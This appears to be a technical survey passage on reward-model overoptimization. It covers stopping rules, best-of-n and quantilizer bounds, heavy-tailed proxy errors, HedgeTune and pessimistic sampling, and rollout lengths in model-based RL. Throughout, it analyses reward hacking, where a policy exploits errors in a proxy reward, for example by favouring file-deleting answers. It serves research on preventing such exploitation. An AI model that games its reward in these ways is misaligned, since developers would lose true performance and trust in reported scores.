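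The experiments varied the strength of regularization, which keeps the policy partly random, rather than the number of training steps. They solved for the policy at 27 strengths, using two forms of regularization. One gave the policy a bonus for randomness, and the other made it choose actions with probabilities based on their optimal values. Weakening the regularization moves the policy from nearly random to optimal for the proxy, along a path that approximates steepest ascent. Stopping early in these experiments therefore meant keeping some regularization, and the stopping rule was not tested on the noisy updates of an ordinary training run.

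The true reward peaked and then fell in 19.3% of the 30,400 data points without the stopping rule and never fell with it, although the calculation failed for numerical reasons in 320 cases. The researchers created both rewards and could give the rule the correct angle θ, so this result confirms that the theorem works in practice when θ is known. The 19.3% also reflects the use of random rewards, and a reward model trained on human judgments could differ from the true reward more systematically.

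The rule was expensive. The average loss of true reward ranged from 10% to 44%, depending on the environment:

| Environment | Average loss | Median loss |
|---|---|---|
| Grid with a cliff | 44% | 42–44% |
| Grid with a rewarded path | 41% | 36–37% |
| Plain grid | 29–31% | 21–22% |
| Tree | 20–21% | 9–10% |
| Random environment | 10% | 0.1% |

Training stops as soon as the return could fall under any reward function within θ of the proxy, even though it would keep rising under most of them. In the three-answer example, if the proxy had been exactly right, stopping at the turn would have given a return of 4.56 instead of 5. The losses were smaller when θ was small.

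Stopping early did not always help, even when unrestricted training would have caused a fall in true reward. The paper fits a line to these cases, measuring the fall on a scale where the worst policy scores 0 and the best scores 1. On that line, the rule loses about 39% of the true reward when the fall is tiny and breaks even only when the fall is about 0.21. Individual cases vary widely around the line. Karwowski and colleagues recommend the method for situations where avoiding a fall is essential.

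The paper also proves an upper bound on the loss: the largest distance between any two points of the polytope, minus the distance travelled times cos(θ). This bound guarantees very little when training stops near its starting point. Another method in the paper replaces the stopping rule with a penalty on the part of the occupancy measure perpendicular to the proxy. This method is a form of pessimism, since it searches all policies for the one with the best worst-case return, and it requires the same bound on θ.

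Karwowski and colleagues report in an appendix that the falls were milder for myopic agents, meaning those with a low discount factor γ. The effect was small. In their fitted line, the average fall grew from 0.003 at γ = 0 to 0.010 at γ = 1, and the correlation was only 0.07. This is weak support for using a short horizon to protect against a wrong reward. The result also differs from that of Jiang and colleagues, who shortened only the planner's horizon, because here γ is part of the environment and lowering it also makes the true return shortsighted. The size of the fall was more strongly correlated with the angle between the rewards (0.29).

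### Estimating the distance and the angle for large networks

To apply the rule to a language model, a designer would need the distance between the occupancy measures of successive policies. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating occupancy measures from sampled trajectories, but warn that this may be resource-intensive and noisy. Counting samples doesn't work for long texts. If a designer draws 1,000 answers from each of two policies and no text appears twice, the counts give the same distance whether or not the policy has changed. The designer can compute each text's probability from the language model, but the distance uses squared differences in probability, so the few most likely texts dominate it.

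The threshold is also hard to compute, because the length of the projected proxy depends on the proxy reward for every state-action pair. Karwowski and colleagues give an exact formula for the projection, but it takes too much computation in environments with many states. They designed an alternative that trains two auxiliary functions, but did not implement it. A learned dynamics model adds another problem, because occupancy measures estimated from its simulated trajectories include the model's errors.

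The angle θ is harder still, partly because it weights every state-action pair equally, however rarely a policy would encounter it. If we add 1,000 nonsense answers to the three-answer example, each with a true reward of 0, and the proxy scores half of them 1 and the other half −1, θ rises from 22° to 79°, even though the proxy still ranks the same answer highest. If training started from a random choice among all the answers, the rule would stop it once the nonsense answers scored −1 were gone. At that point the concise and padded answers would together have a probability of about 1%. If the true rewards of the nonsense answers matched their proxy scores, θ would be only 2.5°, although the proxy would still prefer the padded answer to the concise one.

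Readers raised similar objections to the authors' post about the paper, also titled *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*. One guessed that the rule would stop training too early to be useful, because some conceivable true reward would always be about to fall. Another replied, correctly, that a bound on the angle excludes the rewards most opposed to the proxy. But even with a bound of 60°, training stops once the proxy gain per unit of distance drops below 87% of its initial rate.

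John Wentworth objected that Goodhart's law concerns generalization, since the typical proxy works in familiar conditions and fails completely outside them. His example was a British bounty on dead snakes; people farmed snakes to collect it. One of the authors agreed that two rewards can look close on the states a policy currently visits and still be far apart by the paper's measure. A designer who estimates θ from current data may therefore set it too low, which removes the guarantee.

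Measuring a reward model's accuracy on test data doesn't solve the problem either. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri et al. (2025) prove that a sufficiently low test error guarantees a low worst-case loss from optimizing the reward model. But they also show that for any fixed test error, there are realistic data distributions under which the loss can still be high. They find similar problems even when regularization keeps the policy close to a reference policy.

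A designer who can measure the true reward, for instance by asking experts, can estimate θ directly. Karwowski and colleagues describe a training procedure based on this idea. When the stopping rule is triggered, the designer collects more information about the true reward, improves the proxy, lowers the bound on θ and resumes training. They prove that this procedure reaches the best policy for the true reward if each round of feedback gives a valid bound and the bounds shrink to zero. With measurements of the true reward, the designer can also use simpler checks, such as the running correlation between proxy and true reward that *Better Call Reward* (2026) uses to diagnose overoptimization in legal reasoning models.

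Some recent methods use quantities that are easier to estimate. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains a classifier to estimate the ratio between the occupancy measures of the current policy and a reference policy, then uses that ratio to construct a worst-case reward for the policy to train on. This is closer to the penalty method of Karwowski and colleagues than to their stopping rule. *EPIG-Tree* (2026), a method for deciding how many continuations to sample at each branching point, measures distance by the square root of the KL divergence and subtracts an estimated cost of overoptimization that grows with that distance. The size of that cost depends on a coefficient, which replaces θ as the number that has to be chosen correctly. According to the paper, this part of the method still needs testing with proxy rewards at a larger scale.

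Other theories don't use the polytope. In *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), selecting for higher proxy scores lowers the expected value of the true goal if extreme errors in the proxy are common enough compared with extreme values of the true goal. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that a sufficiently capable optimizer causes a catastrophe unless the proxy contains an enormous amount of information about the true reward. It also proves that, even with little information, some proxy improves on the status quo if the optimizer's capabilities are limited enough. This second result supports limiting optimization in principle, but it only shows that such a proxy exists, so a designer can't use it to decide when to stop a particular training run.

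## Theory: what a small best-of-n budget guarantees

The stopping rule of Karwowski and colleagues protects the true reward only if the designer knows roughly how far the proxy is from it. Best-of-*n* sampling has a weaker guarantee that doesn't depend on knowing this distance. A small *n* limits how much more likely any given output is than under the reference policy, however wrong the reward model is.

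### The factor-n guarantee

Best-of-*n* can only return an output that appears among its *n* samples. If the reference policy produces output *y* with probability π_ref(y), the chance that *y* appears at least once in *n* samples is at most *n* times as large. The probability π_n(y) that best-of-*n* returns *y* therefore satisfies

π_n(y) ≤ n × π_ref(y)

Now let h(y) be the harm done by output *y*, which is never negative. Multiplying both sides by h(y) and adding up over all outputs gives

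expected harm under best-of-n ≤ n × expected harm under the reference policy

The reward model does not appear in this derivation. The bound would hold even if an adversary picked the output from the samples.

Suppose one in a million answers from a coding assistant contains a command that deletes the user's files, and the reward model mistakenly scores those answers above all others. Best-of-16 returns such an answer whenever at least one of the 16 samples contains the command. This has probability 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^16, or about 0.0016%, and no other reward model could make it higher. Over ten million requests, the expected number of these answers rises from 10 to at most 160.

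The inequality also limits good outputs. If the reference policy writes a brilliant proof once in a million attempts, best-of-16 returns one at most 0.0016% of the time, even with a perfect reward model.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), analyzed a similar limit in a 2016 paper on "quantilizers". A quantilizer starts from a trusted distribution of actions, such as those a person might take, ranks them by expected utility, and picks one at random from the top fraction *q*. According to MIRI's announcement of the work, *New paper* (2015), choosing from the top 10% causes at most 10 times as much expected harm as following the trusted distribution, and choosing from the top 1% causes at most 100 times as much.

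A quantilizer with *q* = 1/16 and best-of-16 each make any output at most 16 times more likely. The quantilizer reaches this limit for every output in the top sixteenth by proxy score and drops the rest. Best-of-16 returns an output from below the top sixteenth about 36% of the time. Its outputs average the 94th percentile of the proxy, compared with the 97th for the quantilizer.

The guarantee depends on harm never being negative, and this condition is stricter than it looks. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, restates Taylor's result in terms of the proxy's errors. Suppose the proxy overrates the reference policy's outputs by at most *k* on average, and never underrates any output by more than *c*. The true reward of a quantilizer is then at least

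proxy reward − k/q − c(1/q − 1)

The proof uses only the limit on each action's probability, so the same formula covers best-of-*n* with 1/*q* replaced by *n*. If *k* is 0.01 and the proxy never underrates any output, the loss from best-of-16 is at most 0.16. But if the proxy can underrate outputs by up to 0.1, the bound rises to 1.66, which is useless for rewards between 0 and 1. The average error can look small because mild underrating of many ordinary outputs cancels severe overrating of a few. Selection can then favour the overrated outputs.

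Carey proves that if the proxy can underrate outputs without limit, only imitating the reference policy has any guarantee. If underrating is limited, no strategy with the same cap on probabilities has a better worst-case guarantee than the quantilizer.

Carey also tested quantilizers on three control tasks with misleading proxies. In one, a robot was meant to hop forward but was rewarded for how far it leaned, and an ordinary reinforcement learning agent leaned over and fell. Quantilizers did better than ordinary agents on all three tasks. But they clearly beat plain imitation only on the hopping task, with *q* = 0.01, and did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two, including a pinball game that was the only task to which the theoretical guarantee applied. Carey notes that the quantilizers were networks trained on a sample of selected demonstrations, so they only approximated the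 strategy that the theorem covers.

The same limit can apply to learned dynamics models. Carey notes that other researchers had independently developed quantilization as a planning method, with predicted return as the proxy. If a planner draws *n* plans from the policy that collected the data and carries out the one with the highest predicted return, no plan becomes more than *n* times as likely as it was under that policy, however long the rollouts are.

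### Why the same KL divergence guarantees much less

A designer who trains the policy instead of sampling from it might stop training when the policy's KL divergence from the reference policy reaches that of best-of-16, and expect similar protection. If the reference policy's outputs are ranked by proxy score, each has a percentile *u* between 0 and 1. For best-of-*n* to return an output at *u*, the other *n* − 1 samples must all score lower, so the density ratio between best-of-*n* and the reference policy is *n*u^(*n*−1), which reaches its maximum of *n* at *u* = 1. Averaging the logarithm of this ratio over best-of-*n* outputs gives Gao and colleagues' formula for the KL divergence, ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, which is 1.84 nats for *n* = 16 (slightly less if some outputs tie).

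A different policy can keep its KL divergence within 1.84 nats and still return the file-deleting answers 16.5% of the time. The density ratio for those answers is about 165,000, but its logarithm is only 12.0, so they add 0.165 × 12.0 = 1.99 nats. All other answers become slightly less likely, which subtracts 0.15. This policy has the same KL divergence as best-of-16 but returns the harmful answers about 10,000 times more often than best-of-16 could.

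The gap is larger for rarer outputs:

| Base probability of the harmful outputs | Maximum under best-of-16 | Maximum for any policy within 1.84 nats |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 14.9% | 54.7% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.6% | 36.0% |
| 1 in a million | 0.0016% | 16.5% |
| 1 in a billion | 0.0000016% | 10.5% |

If harmful outputs are a thousand times rarer, their maximum probability under best-of-16 is a thousand times lower, but the maximum under the KL limit barely changes. To guarantee a maximum of 0.0016% for the one-in-a-million class through KL alone, the designer would have to stop training at about 0.00003 nats, which would leave the policy almost unchanged.

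These are worst cases. To reach 16.5%, training would have to use its whole KL budget on one class of outputs, and a short run might never sample an answer that rare. But an optimizer tends to move towards whatever the reward model overrates, and the KL limit does not stop it from using the whole budget there.

### Heavy-tailed errors

The harm in the table comes from how often a bad output appears. If proxy scores can also be extremely large, a policy can raise its average score with almost no change in KL divergence. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves this for heavy-tailed scores, where the probability of exceeding a value *x* falls more slowly than any exponential function of *x*. For any average score, however high, and any KL divergence above zero, however small, some policy reaches that score at that divergence.

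The proof moves a small amount of probability to extreme scores. Suppose the probability of a score above *x* is 1/*x*², for *x* of at least 1. The average score is then 2, and scores above a million have probability one in a trillion. A policy that raises this probability to one in 10,000, and otherwise behaves like the reference policy, has an average score of about 200 at a KL divergence below 0.002 nats. If the probability of a score above *x* were instead e^(−*x*), the distribution would not be heavy-tailed, and the same change would require about 100 nats. Best-of-16 on the heavy-tailed scores would raise the average from 2 to only about 7, and the factor-*n* guarantee rules out an average above 32.

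A policy this close to the reference policy is nearly as good as the reference policy. The "catastrophe" in the title is that the proxy rises without limit while the true reward ends up no higher than it started. But Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty can raise the true reward to any level.

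They find a similar difference between heavy-tailed and light-tailed errors when the optimizer keeps only outputs whose proxy score exceeds a threshold, as a quantilizer does, again assuming independent errors. As the threshold rises, heavy-tailed errors increasingly determine which outputs are kept, and the average true reward returns to its level under the reference policy. If the errors have very light tails, the true reward keeps growing, as it did with the normally distributed noise of Gao and colleagues. A small *n* or a large *q* can therefore limit the harm from heavy-tailed errors, but selecting harder when errors are heavy-tailed won't gain much true reward.

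Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, and concluded that their scores appear light-tailed. The larger model's scores on 16,000 texts from a chat model looked roughly normal, as did the smaller model's scores on random tokens. The larger model's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. They also searched directly for texts whose scores from the larger model were too high. Using the best one 1% of the time would have required a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and raised the average score by less than 0.03. Light-tailed scores suggest that the errors are light-tailed too, although the errors are probably not independent of the true reward.

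A bounded reward function also rules out the unlimited gains in the theorem, but the 16.5% in the table is still possible, because it requires only that the reward model score the harmful answers higher than the others.

### How the guarantee wears away

The factor-*n* guarantee holds without retuning when the reward model changes, but it is relative to the reference policy. Developers often train a new policy on the outputs that best-of-*n* selected, then sample from that policy. Each round can multiply a probability by *n*, so four rounds of best-of-16 allow a factor of 16⁴ = 65,536.

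If the same reward model selects each time and each new policy reproduces the selected outputs exactly, the four rounds are equivalent to best-of-65,536. The share of file-deleting answers can then rise from one in a million to 6.3%. Replacing the reward model between rounds doesn't lower the maximum factor, because the bound holds for any selection method. Actual retraining may exceed that factor, because a network trained on selected outputs generalizes from them, as Carey's quantilizers did, and can make some outputs more than 16 times as likely in a single round.

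The effect of selection can also compound within a single task. An agent that picks the best of 16 candidate actions at each of ten steps can make a particular sequence of actions 16¹⁰ (about a trillion) times as likely. MIRI reports that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, and this compounding is one way that can happen. If the agent instead draws 16 complete plans and chooses once, the factor is at most 16.

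The guarantee is weak if the reference policy already exploits the reward model. If 1% of its outputs are exploits, best-of-16 can return one 14.9% of the time, and if 10% are, 81.5% of the time. The designer can find common exploits by reading samples from the reference policy, but finding those with a base rate of one in a million would take millions of samples.

### The hacking threshold

Even when the guarantee holds, it doesn't indicate which *n* gives the highest true reward. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, analyze this question using score percentiles. Let r(*u*) be the true reward of outputs at percentile *u* of the proxy. The average true reward under best-of-*n* is r(*u*) weighted by the density ratio from before:

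f(n) = ∫ r(u) × n u^(n−1) du, with u running from 0 to 1

As *n* grows, best-of-*n* puts more weight on the highest proxy scores. The hacking threshold is the value of *n* beyond which f(*n*) falls while the proxy score and the KL divergence keep rising.

For example, let r(*u*) be *u* − *u*^20/2. The true reward then rises with the proxy up to the 89th percentile and falls to 0.5 at the top. The average true reward is 0.48 for a single sample, 0.75 for *n* = 8, 0.72 for *n* = 16 and 0.57 for *n* = 100. The threshold is 8. If a better reward model changes the last term to *u*^100/2, the true reward peaks at the 96th percentile and the threshold rises to 15. Keeping *n* at 8 would then lose some of the better model's benefit, and using *n* = 15 with the worse model would exceed its threshold.

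The paper's inevitability theorem states that for any bounded true reward, f(*n*) either moves in one direction throughout or turns exactly once. Which of four curves appears depends on whether the true reward rises or falls with the proxy at the two ends of the scale:

| Curve as *n* grows | True reward among the lowest proxy scores | True reward among the highest proxy scores |
|---|---|---|
| Steady improvement | Rises with the proxy | Rises with the proxy |
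| Reward hacking: improvement, then decline | Rises | Falls |
| "Reward grokking": decline, then improvement | Falls | Rises |
| Immediate decline | Falls | Falls |

The theorem is too broad as stated. If r(*u*) is 13*u* − 23*u*² + 12*u*³, the true reward rises at both ends of the scale, so the table predicts steady improvement as *n* grows. But the average true reward rises from 1.83 at *n* = 1 to 1.97 at *n* = 2, falls to 1.88 at *n* = 10, and then climbs towards 2. It doesn't exceed its value at *n* = 2 until *n* reaches 80. The proof fails because it applies a theorem about a fixed function to one that changes with *n*. The conclusion holds if r(*u*) itself changes direction at most once, for example if the true reward rises with the proxy up to some percentile and falls after it.

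The turning point can also lie below *n* = 1, which happens when the true reward peaks among outputs with low proxy scores. Every extra sample then makes the result worse, although the table classifies the case as reward hacking.

To find the threshold, Khalaf and colleagues set the derivative of f(*n*) to zero:

∫ r(u) × (1 + n ln u) × u^(n−1) du = 0

The factor 1 + *n* ln *u* is positive above the percentile e^(−1/*n*), which is the 88th for *n* = 8, and negative below it. Increasing *n* moves probability from outputs below this percentile to outputs above it. At the threshold value of *n*, the gain in true reward from this shift is zero. Their algorithm, HedgeTune, takes a set of outputs with both proxy and true scores, converts the proxy scores to percentiles, solves the equation for *n* numerically and rounds the answer to a whole number.

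The algorithm needs true scores, especially for the top outputs, which largely determine whether a high *n* is safe. Out of 1,000 labelled outputs, only about 60 are in the top sixteenth and 10 in the top 1%. Khalaf and colleagues suggest a one-time calibration using a language model as judge, or a stronger reward model that is too slow for regular use. The threshold is then correct for the chosen model's preferences, including any mistakes it makes.

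The main experiment used a separate reward model, trained on human preferences, to supply the true scores. It covered 800 prompts with 12,600 outputs each, about ten million in total, and used small proxy models trained on between 10,000 and 80,000 comparisons. HedgeTune found the peak in the runs where the true reward rose and then fell. In other runs, the proxy conflicted with the true reward from the start, so the best choice was the reference policy itself. The paper recommends an ordinary search over settings for designers who don't have true scores.

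They also tested soft best-of-*n*, which picks one of the *n* samples at random but favours higher-scoring ones, to a degree set by a temperature. In a synthetic test where the proxy was wrong about only the top 5% of outputs, tuning the temperature raised the true reward by about 10% over ordinary best-of-*n*, starting at around 50 samples. The factor-*n* guarantee also covers soft best-of-*n*, because it still returns one of *n* samples.

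### Coverage and the best number of samples

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) bounds the regret of best-of-*n*, meaning the gap in true reward between it and a better target policy, without assuming anything about the shape of r(*u*). The bound depends on ε, the reward model's root-mean-square error on the reference policy's outputs, and on coverage, *C*. Coverage is the probability of an output under the target policy divided by its probability under the reference policy, averaged over the target policy's outputs. If the reference policy solves a maths problem 5% of the time and the target policy always gives one of those solutions, in the same proportions, then *C* is 20.

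A high *C* means that good outputs are rare under the reference policy, which makes the problem harder for every method. Huang and colleagues prove that when *C* is at least 16, no method working from samples and an imperfect reward model can guarantee regret below ε√*C*/4. With *C* = 20 and ε = 0.05, that minimum is 0.056.

For best-of-*n*, once *n* is large enough relative to *C*, the regret is at most a constant times

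R_max × C × ln(R_max/ε)/n + ε√n

where R_max is the largest possible reward. The part divided by *n* is the risk that no good output appears among the samples, and it shrinks as *n* grows. The other part, ε√*n*, is the cost of trusting the reward model, and it follows from the factor-*n* guarantee. A squared error is never negative, so it can take the place of harm. The average squared error on the selected outputs is at most *n*ε², which makes the average error at most ε√*n*. With ε = 0.05 this is 0.2 for 16 samples. It reaches 1 for 400 samples, when an output with a perfect proxy score could be worthless.

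The *n* that minimizes the bound is proportional to (*C*/ε)^(2/3), up to a logarithmic factor. If the reward model's error is an eighth as large, this *n* is about four times as large. The designer can't calculate *n* from this formula, because the theorem doesn't specify the constants and *C* and ε are usually unknown. Both also vary from prompt to prompt. Huang and colleagues warn that it may be impossible to know where the decline begins for a particular prompt.

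They also prove that the decline is real, because for any sufficiently large *n* there are cases with good coverage in which the regret is at least about ε√*n*. For every *n*, there are also cases in which it is at least about ε^(2/3). If the reward model's error falls by a factor of 1,000, this limit falls only by a factor of 100, while the limit for the best possible method falls by a factor of 1,000. As a safeguard against the reward model's errors, *n* is "only a weak one at best". Best-of-*n* falls short because *n* has to be both large enough to find good outputs and small enough to limit the effect of those errors.

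Best-of-*n* does much better when the largest density ratio between the target and the reference policy is small, not just the average ratio. It then nearly matches the best possible guarantee if *n* is set to the largest ratio times a logarithmic factor. The maths problem is such a case, because every correct solution has the same ratio of 20. With 60 samples, the chance that none is correct is below 5%.

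### A pessimistic alternative

Huang and colleagues propose InferenceTimePessimism, a method in which the number of samples controls the search for good outputs and a separate setting, β, limits how much the method relies on the reward model. It gives each output a weight of (score − λ)/β, or zero if that is negative, and chooses λ so that the weights average 1. It then draws outputs from the reference policy, accepts each with a probability proportional to its weight, and returns the first one it accepts.

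Suppose four equally likely outputs have scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. With β = 0.4, the method returns them with probabilities of 6%, 19%, 31% and 44%. With β = 0.1, it drops the two lowest and returns the others 25% and 75% of the time. Drawing more samples brings the method closer to these probabilities, but no number of samples makes any output more than roughly R_max/β times as likely. This limit is set by β, whereas the limit in the factor-*n* guarantee is set by *n*.

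This rule exactly maximizes the proxy minus β times the χ² divergence from the reference policy, which is half the average squared difference between the density ratio and 1. Squaring penalizes large ratios more heavily than the logarithm in KL does. Best-of-16 has a χ² divergence of 3.6. The policy that returned file-deleting answers 16.5% of the time has the same KL divergence as best-of-16, but its χ² divergence is about 13,700. A policy with a χ² divergence of 3.6 could return those answers at most 0.27% of the time, which is still far above the 0.0016% for best-of-16 but much closer to it than 16.5%. An exactly solved KL penalty also limits the density ratio, but only to e^(R_max/β). With R_max = 1 and β = 0.1, that limit is about 22,000, compared with roughly 10 for the χ² penalty.

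With β set to ε/√*C* and enough samples, the pessimistic method matches the best possible regret up to a constant. Huang and colleagues call it "scaling-monotonic", meaning that for a fixed β the guarantee still holds as the number of samples grows. They note in a footnote that the method's true reward can still fall if it starts above the guaranteed level, but not below that level.

They compared the methods with 8,192 samples per problem, using Phi-3-Mini, a small language model, as the reference policy. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the weakest of four reward models made best-of-*n* 5.6% less accurate than the reference policy, while the pessimistic method was 0.9% more accurate. With the largest reward model, best-of-*n* gained 13.1% and the pessimistic method 12.4%. Many of the differences across tasks were not statistically significant. They suspect this is because answers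 in these tasks are either right or wrong, so the average and largest density ratios are the same and best-of-*n* is already close to optimal.

The comparison also favoured the pessimistic method, because Huang and colleagues used the best β for each case but fixed *n* at 8,192 for best-of-*n*. It shows that a well-chosen β can prevent the damage from drawing too many samples, but not that the method beats best-of-*n* with a well-chosen *n*. The ideal β depends on the same unknown *C* and ε as the ideal *n*, so a new reward model or reference policy requires a new search for β.

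## Experiments: varying the length of model rollouts

The bounds for branched rollouts don't give designers a usable value for *k*, so the case for short rollouts rests mainly on experiments. In the best-known ones, Janner and colleagues tested MBPO on simulated robots.

### How MBPO trains a policy

The learned dynamics model in MBPO is an ensemble of seven neural networks. Each network takes a state and an action and outputs a normal distribution over the next state and reward. The networks train on different random resamples of the same real data, so their predictions tend to agree where data is plentiful and differ where it is scarce. Training repeats these steps:

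1. Fit the ensemble to all the real transitions collected so far.
2. Take one action in the real environment with the current policy and store the result.
3. Draw 400 states at random from the stored real data. From each one, simulate *k* steps with the current policy, using a randomly chosen network for each step, and store the simulated transitions.
4. Update the policy and its critic 20 to 40 times on the simulated transitions.

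On Hopper, the simulated one-legged robot, steps 2 to 4 run 1,000 times before the algorithm returns to step 1. One such cycle is an epoch. With *k* = 1, an epoch produces 400,000 simulated transitions but only 1,000 new real ones.

The updates in step 4 use soft actor-critic (SAC), a common model-free algorithm, meaning it can learn from real transitions without a dynamics model. SAC trains a critic by bootstrapping and shifts the policy towards actions to which the critic assigns high values, with a bonus for keeping the policy partly random. MBPO without its simulated data is SAC, so comparing the two shows what the model contributes.

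### Rollout lengths on Hopper

The best schedule on Hopper kept the rollout length *k* at 1 for the first 20 epochs and then raised it steadily to 15 by epoch 100. Keeping *k* at 1 throughout preserved much of the benefit. The model was accurate enough to simulate 200 steps, but training on 200-step rollouts worked less well than training on shorter ones. At 500 steps, the predictions were too inaccurate for the policy to learn effectively.

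MBPO learned much faster than SAC. On Ant, a four-legged robot, it performed as well after 300,000 real steps as SAC did after 3 million. MBPO makes more updates per real step, but that alone can't explain the difference. When Janner and colleagues gave SAC as many updates per real step as MBPO on Hopper, SAC learned only slightly faster than before.

On Hopper, simulated and real returns agreed closely, which was one sign that the policy wasn't exploiting the model. In the other environments, returns in the model tended to be lower than the real ones, whereas exploitation would have made them higher. Janner and colleagues suggest that a policy may not exploit the model at all if rollouts are short enough.

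However, these comparisons don't isolate rollout length. The policies had also trained on an ensemble and on a model that kept receiving new data, and the paper has no matching comparison for policies trained on 200- or 500-step rollouts. Elsewhere, Janner and colleagues credit the combination of ensembles and short rollouts.

Choosing *k* also took some tuning. The published settings include four schedules for the benchmark tasks. Some tasks use *k* = 1 throughout, while in others it rises to 15 or 25 by epoch 100 or 300.

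### Fresh data and frozen reward models

MBPO makes 20 to 40 updates per real step, while SAC normally makes one. Over an epoch of 1,000 real steps, that adds up to between 20,000 and 40,000 updates against the same version of the model, which is more than enough for a policy to find the model's errors.

But the policy also acts in the real environment throughout the epoch. Suppose the model wrongly predicts that Hopper can land a very long jump. The policy learns to attempt the jump, the robot falls, and the fall enters the training data. The next version of the model can then predict the fall, and new rollouts can start from the states just before it. Exploitation therefore tends to correct itself, but only after some real falls.

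When a language model trains against a frozen reward model, as in the experiments of Stiennon and colleagues, no new human judgments enter the training data. An error in the reward model, such as overvaluing length, can therefore influence every update in the run.

The Hopper result therefore provides little evidence about how many updates a policy can undergo against a frozen reward model before it exploits the model's errors. A single epoch of MBPO, extended indefinitely, would be a closer comparison. To reproduce MBPO's correction, developers would have to keep collecting human judgments of the current policy's outputs and retraining the reward model on them.

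### Stopping when the ensemble no longer agrees

Kurutach and colleagues limited the number of policy updates instead of the rollout length. Their algorithm, ME-TRPO, simulates whole episodes, which last 100 or 200 steps in their tasks. Its stopping test requires the policy to be improving in more than 70% of the learned models, which means at least four in an ensemble of five. Once the policy has failed this test for 25 updates, policy training pauses while the policy collects another 3,000 real steps (6,000 for the humanoid robot) and the models train on the enlarged dataset.

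The researchers compared this ensemble test with simpler stopping rules, including a fixed cap of 5 or 50 updates. A well-chosen cap performed well, but finding it required a search. The ensemble test did well across environments. Someone still had to choose its 70% threshold and its allowance of 25 updates, so Kurutach and colleagues are not quite accurate when they describe it as adding no extra settings to tune. But the same two values worked for robots as different as a swimmer and a humanoid.

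They also tried stopping according to the policy's real return, which a designer would normally not know during training. This seemingly ideal criterion did not give the best results. It stopped training too cautiously, so the policy explored too little and the dynamics model received poor data. A policy that has begun to exploit the model can be useful, but only while the model is still being updated, because it visits the states where the model most needs correction.

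The ensemble test can miss errors that all the models share. In ME-TRPO, the models train on the same data and differ only in initial weights and data order. If the data contains no falls, as in the ANYmal D recordings, every model may predict that the robot stays upright, and a policy that would make the real robot fall could then pass the test. Using 10 or 20 models instead of 5 improved performance, but adding models doesn't add information about events missing from the data.

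### The best rollout length without fresh data

In offline reinforcement learning, the designer has a fixed set of recorded transitions and the policy doesn't act in the real environment until training is over. This is closer to training against a frozen reward model. MOPO, an offline version of MBPO, compensates for the lack of new data by subtracting a penalty from the reward wherever the dynamics model is uncertain. The MOPO experiments tested only the values 1 and 5 for both the rollout length and the penalty weight.

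Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, searched much more widely. They considered rollout lengths from 1 to 50 and tuned them together with the type of penalty, its weight and the number of networks used to measure uncertainty. They did this separately for 12 datasets, covering three simulated robots and four mixtures of weaker and stronger policies. The search selected these rollout lengths:

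| Dataset | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 12 | 47 | 12 |
| Mixed | 37 | 5 | 47 |
| Medium | 6 | 42 | 14 |
| Medium-expert | 5 | 43 | 37 |

The best rollout length varied widely even for the same robot. On Hopper, it was 5 for the mixed dataset and between 42 and 47 for the other three. No simple rule based on data quality fits the results, since on the other two robots the best length was longest for the mixed dataset.

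With the selected settings, the average score rose from 34.2 for MOPO to 65.2, and the improvement was statistically significant on 9 of the 12 datasets. The individual values of *k* are less certain than the overall pattern, because each score averages only four training runs and the search changed several settings at once. Some of the gain therefore came from better penalties.

Lu and colleagues also tried a single configuration on all the datasets, with *k* fixed at 20 and a penalty weight that adjusted automatically during training. It scored 49.0 on average, achieving about half the improvement that came from tuning each dataset separately. A designer who can't tune *k* can therefore still do fairly well, although in this case the penalty weight was adapting instead.

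Long rollouts worked because the error spiked occasionally instead of simply building up from step to step. Lu and colleagues saw this when they replayed simulated trajectories in the true simulator, where a trajectory could return to realistic states after a spike. A longer rollout is more likely to contain a spike, but the spike doesn't necessarily ruin the steps after it. If the penalty is high during the spikes, the policy learns to avoid them, and the rest of the rollout provides useful data. The best *k* therefore depends on the penalty as well as on the model.

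This kind of tuning is difficult in a real offline problem. Lu and colleagues hope for methods that can evaluate a policy accurately without running it in the environment. Until such methods exist, a designer with only recorded data can't be sure which rollout length is best.

Tuning also matters when the policy does collect new data. Lu and colleagues cite *On the Importance of Hyperparameter Optimization for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang et al., 2021), in which automatic tuning improved performance so much that the trained agent broke the MuJoCo simulator.

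### When one step is already too long

*Stealing That Free Lunch* (Barkley and Fridovich-Keil, 2024) tested a cautious response to this variation, always using *k* = 1, on two collections of simulated robot tasks. On six tasks from OpenAI Gym, the collection that most MBPO research uses, MBPO with one-step rollouts consistently beat SAC. With the same settings on 15 tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, MBPO never produced a policy better than a random one in six tasks, although SAC learned all six. In the other nine, MBPO learned either more slowly than SAC or about as fast.

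Both collections use the same physics engine and similar robots, including a hopper and a humanoid, but they differ in physical parameters, rewards and the conditions that end an episode. Those differences were enough to make a method that had worked well on one collection do worse on the other than using no model.

Barkley and Fridovich-Keil measured the model's error as a percentage of the size of the correct prediction. The error settled well below 25% on the Gym tasks. It stayed above 25% on the six failed tasks and exceeded 100% on the two hopper tasks. A model that always predicted zero would score exactly 100%, so the hopper models did even worse, including on their own training data. Shortening the rollouts couldn't help, because they were already one step long.

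The researchers next looked for better settings on two of the failed tasks. They varied the model's size, its learning rate, how long it trained and how often it was retrained. Some of these changes made the model more accurate, but none improved the policy. Reducing the share of simulated data helped. On one of the tasks, in which a humanoid robot must stand up, even a small amount of simulated data severely reduced the return.

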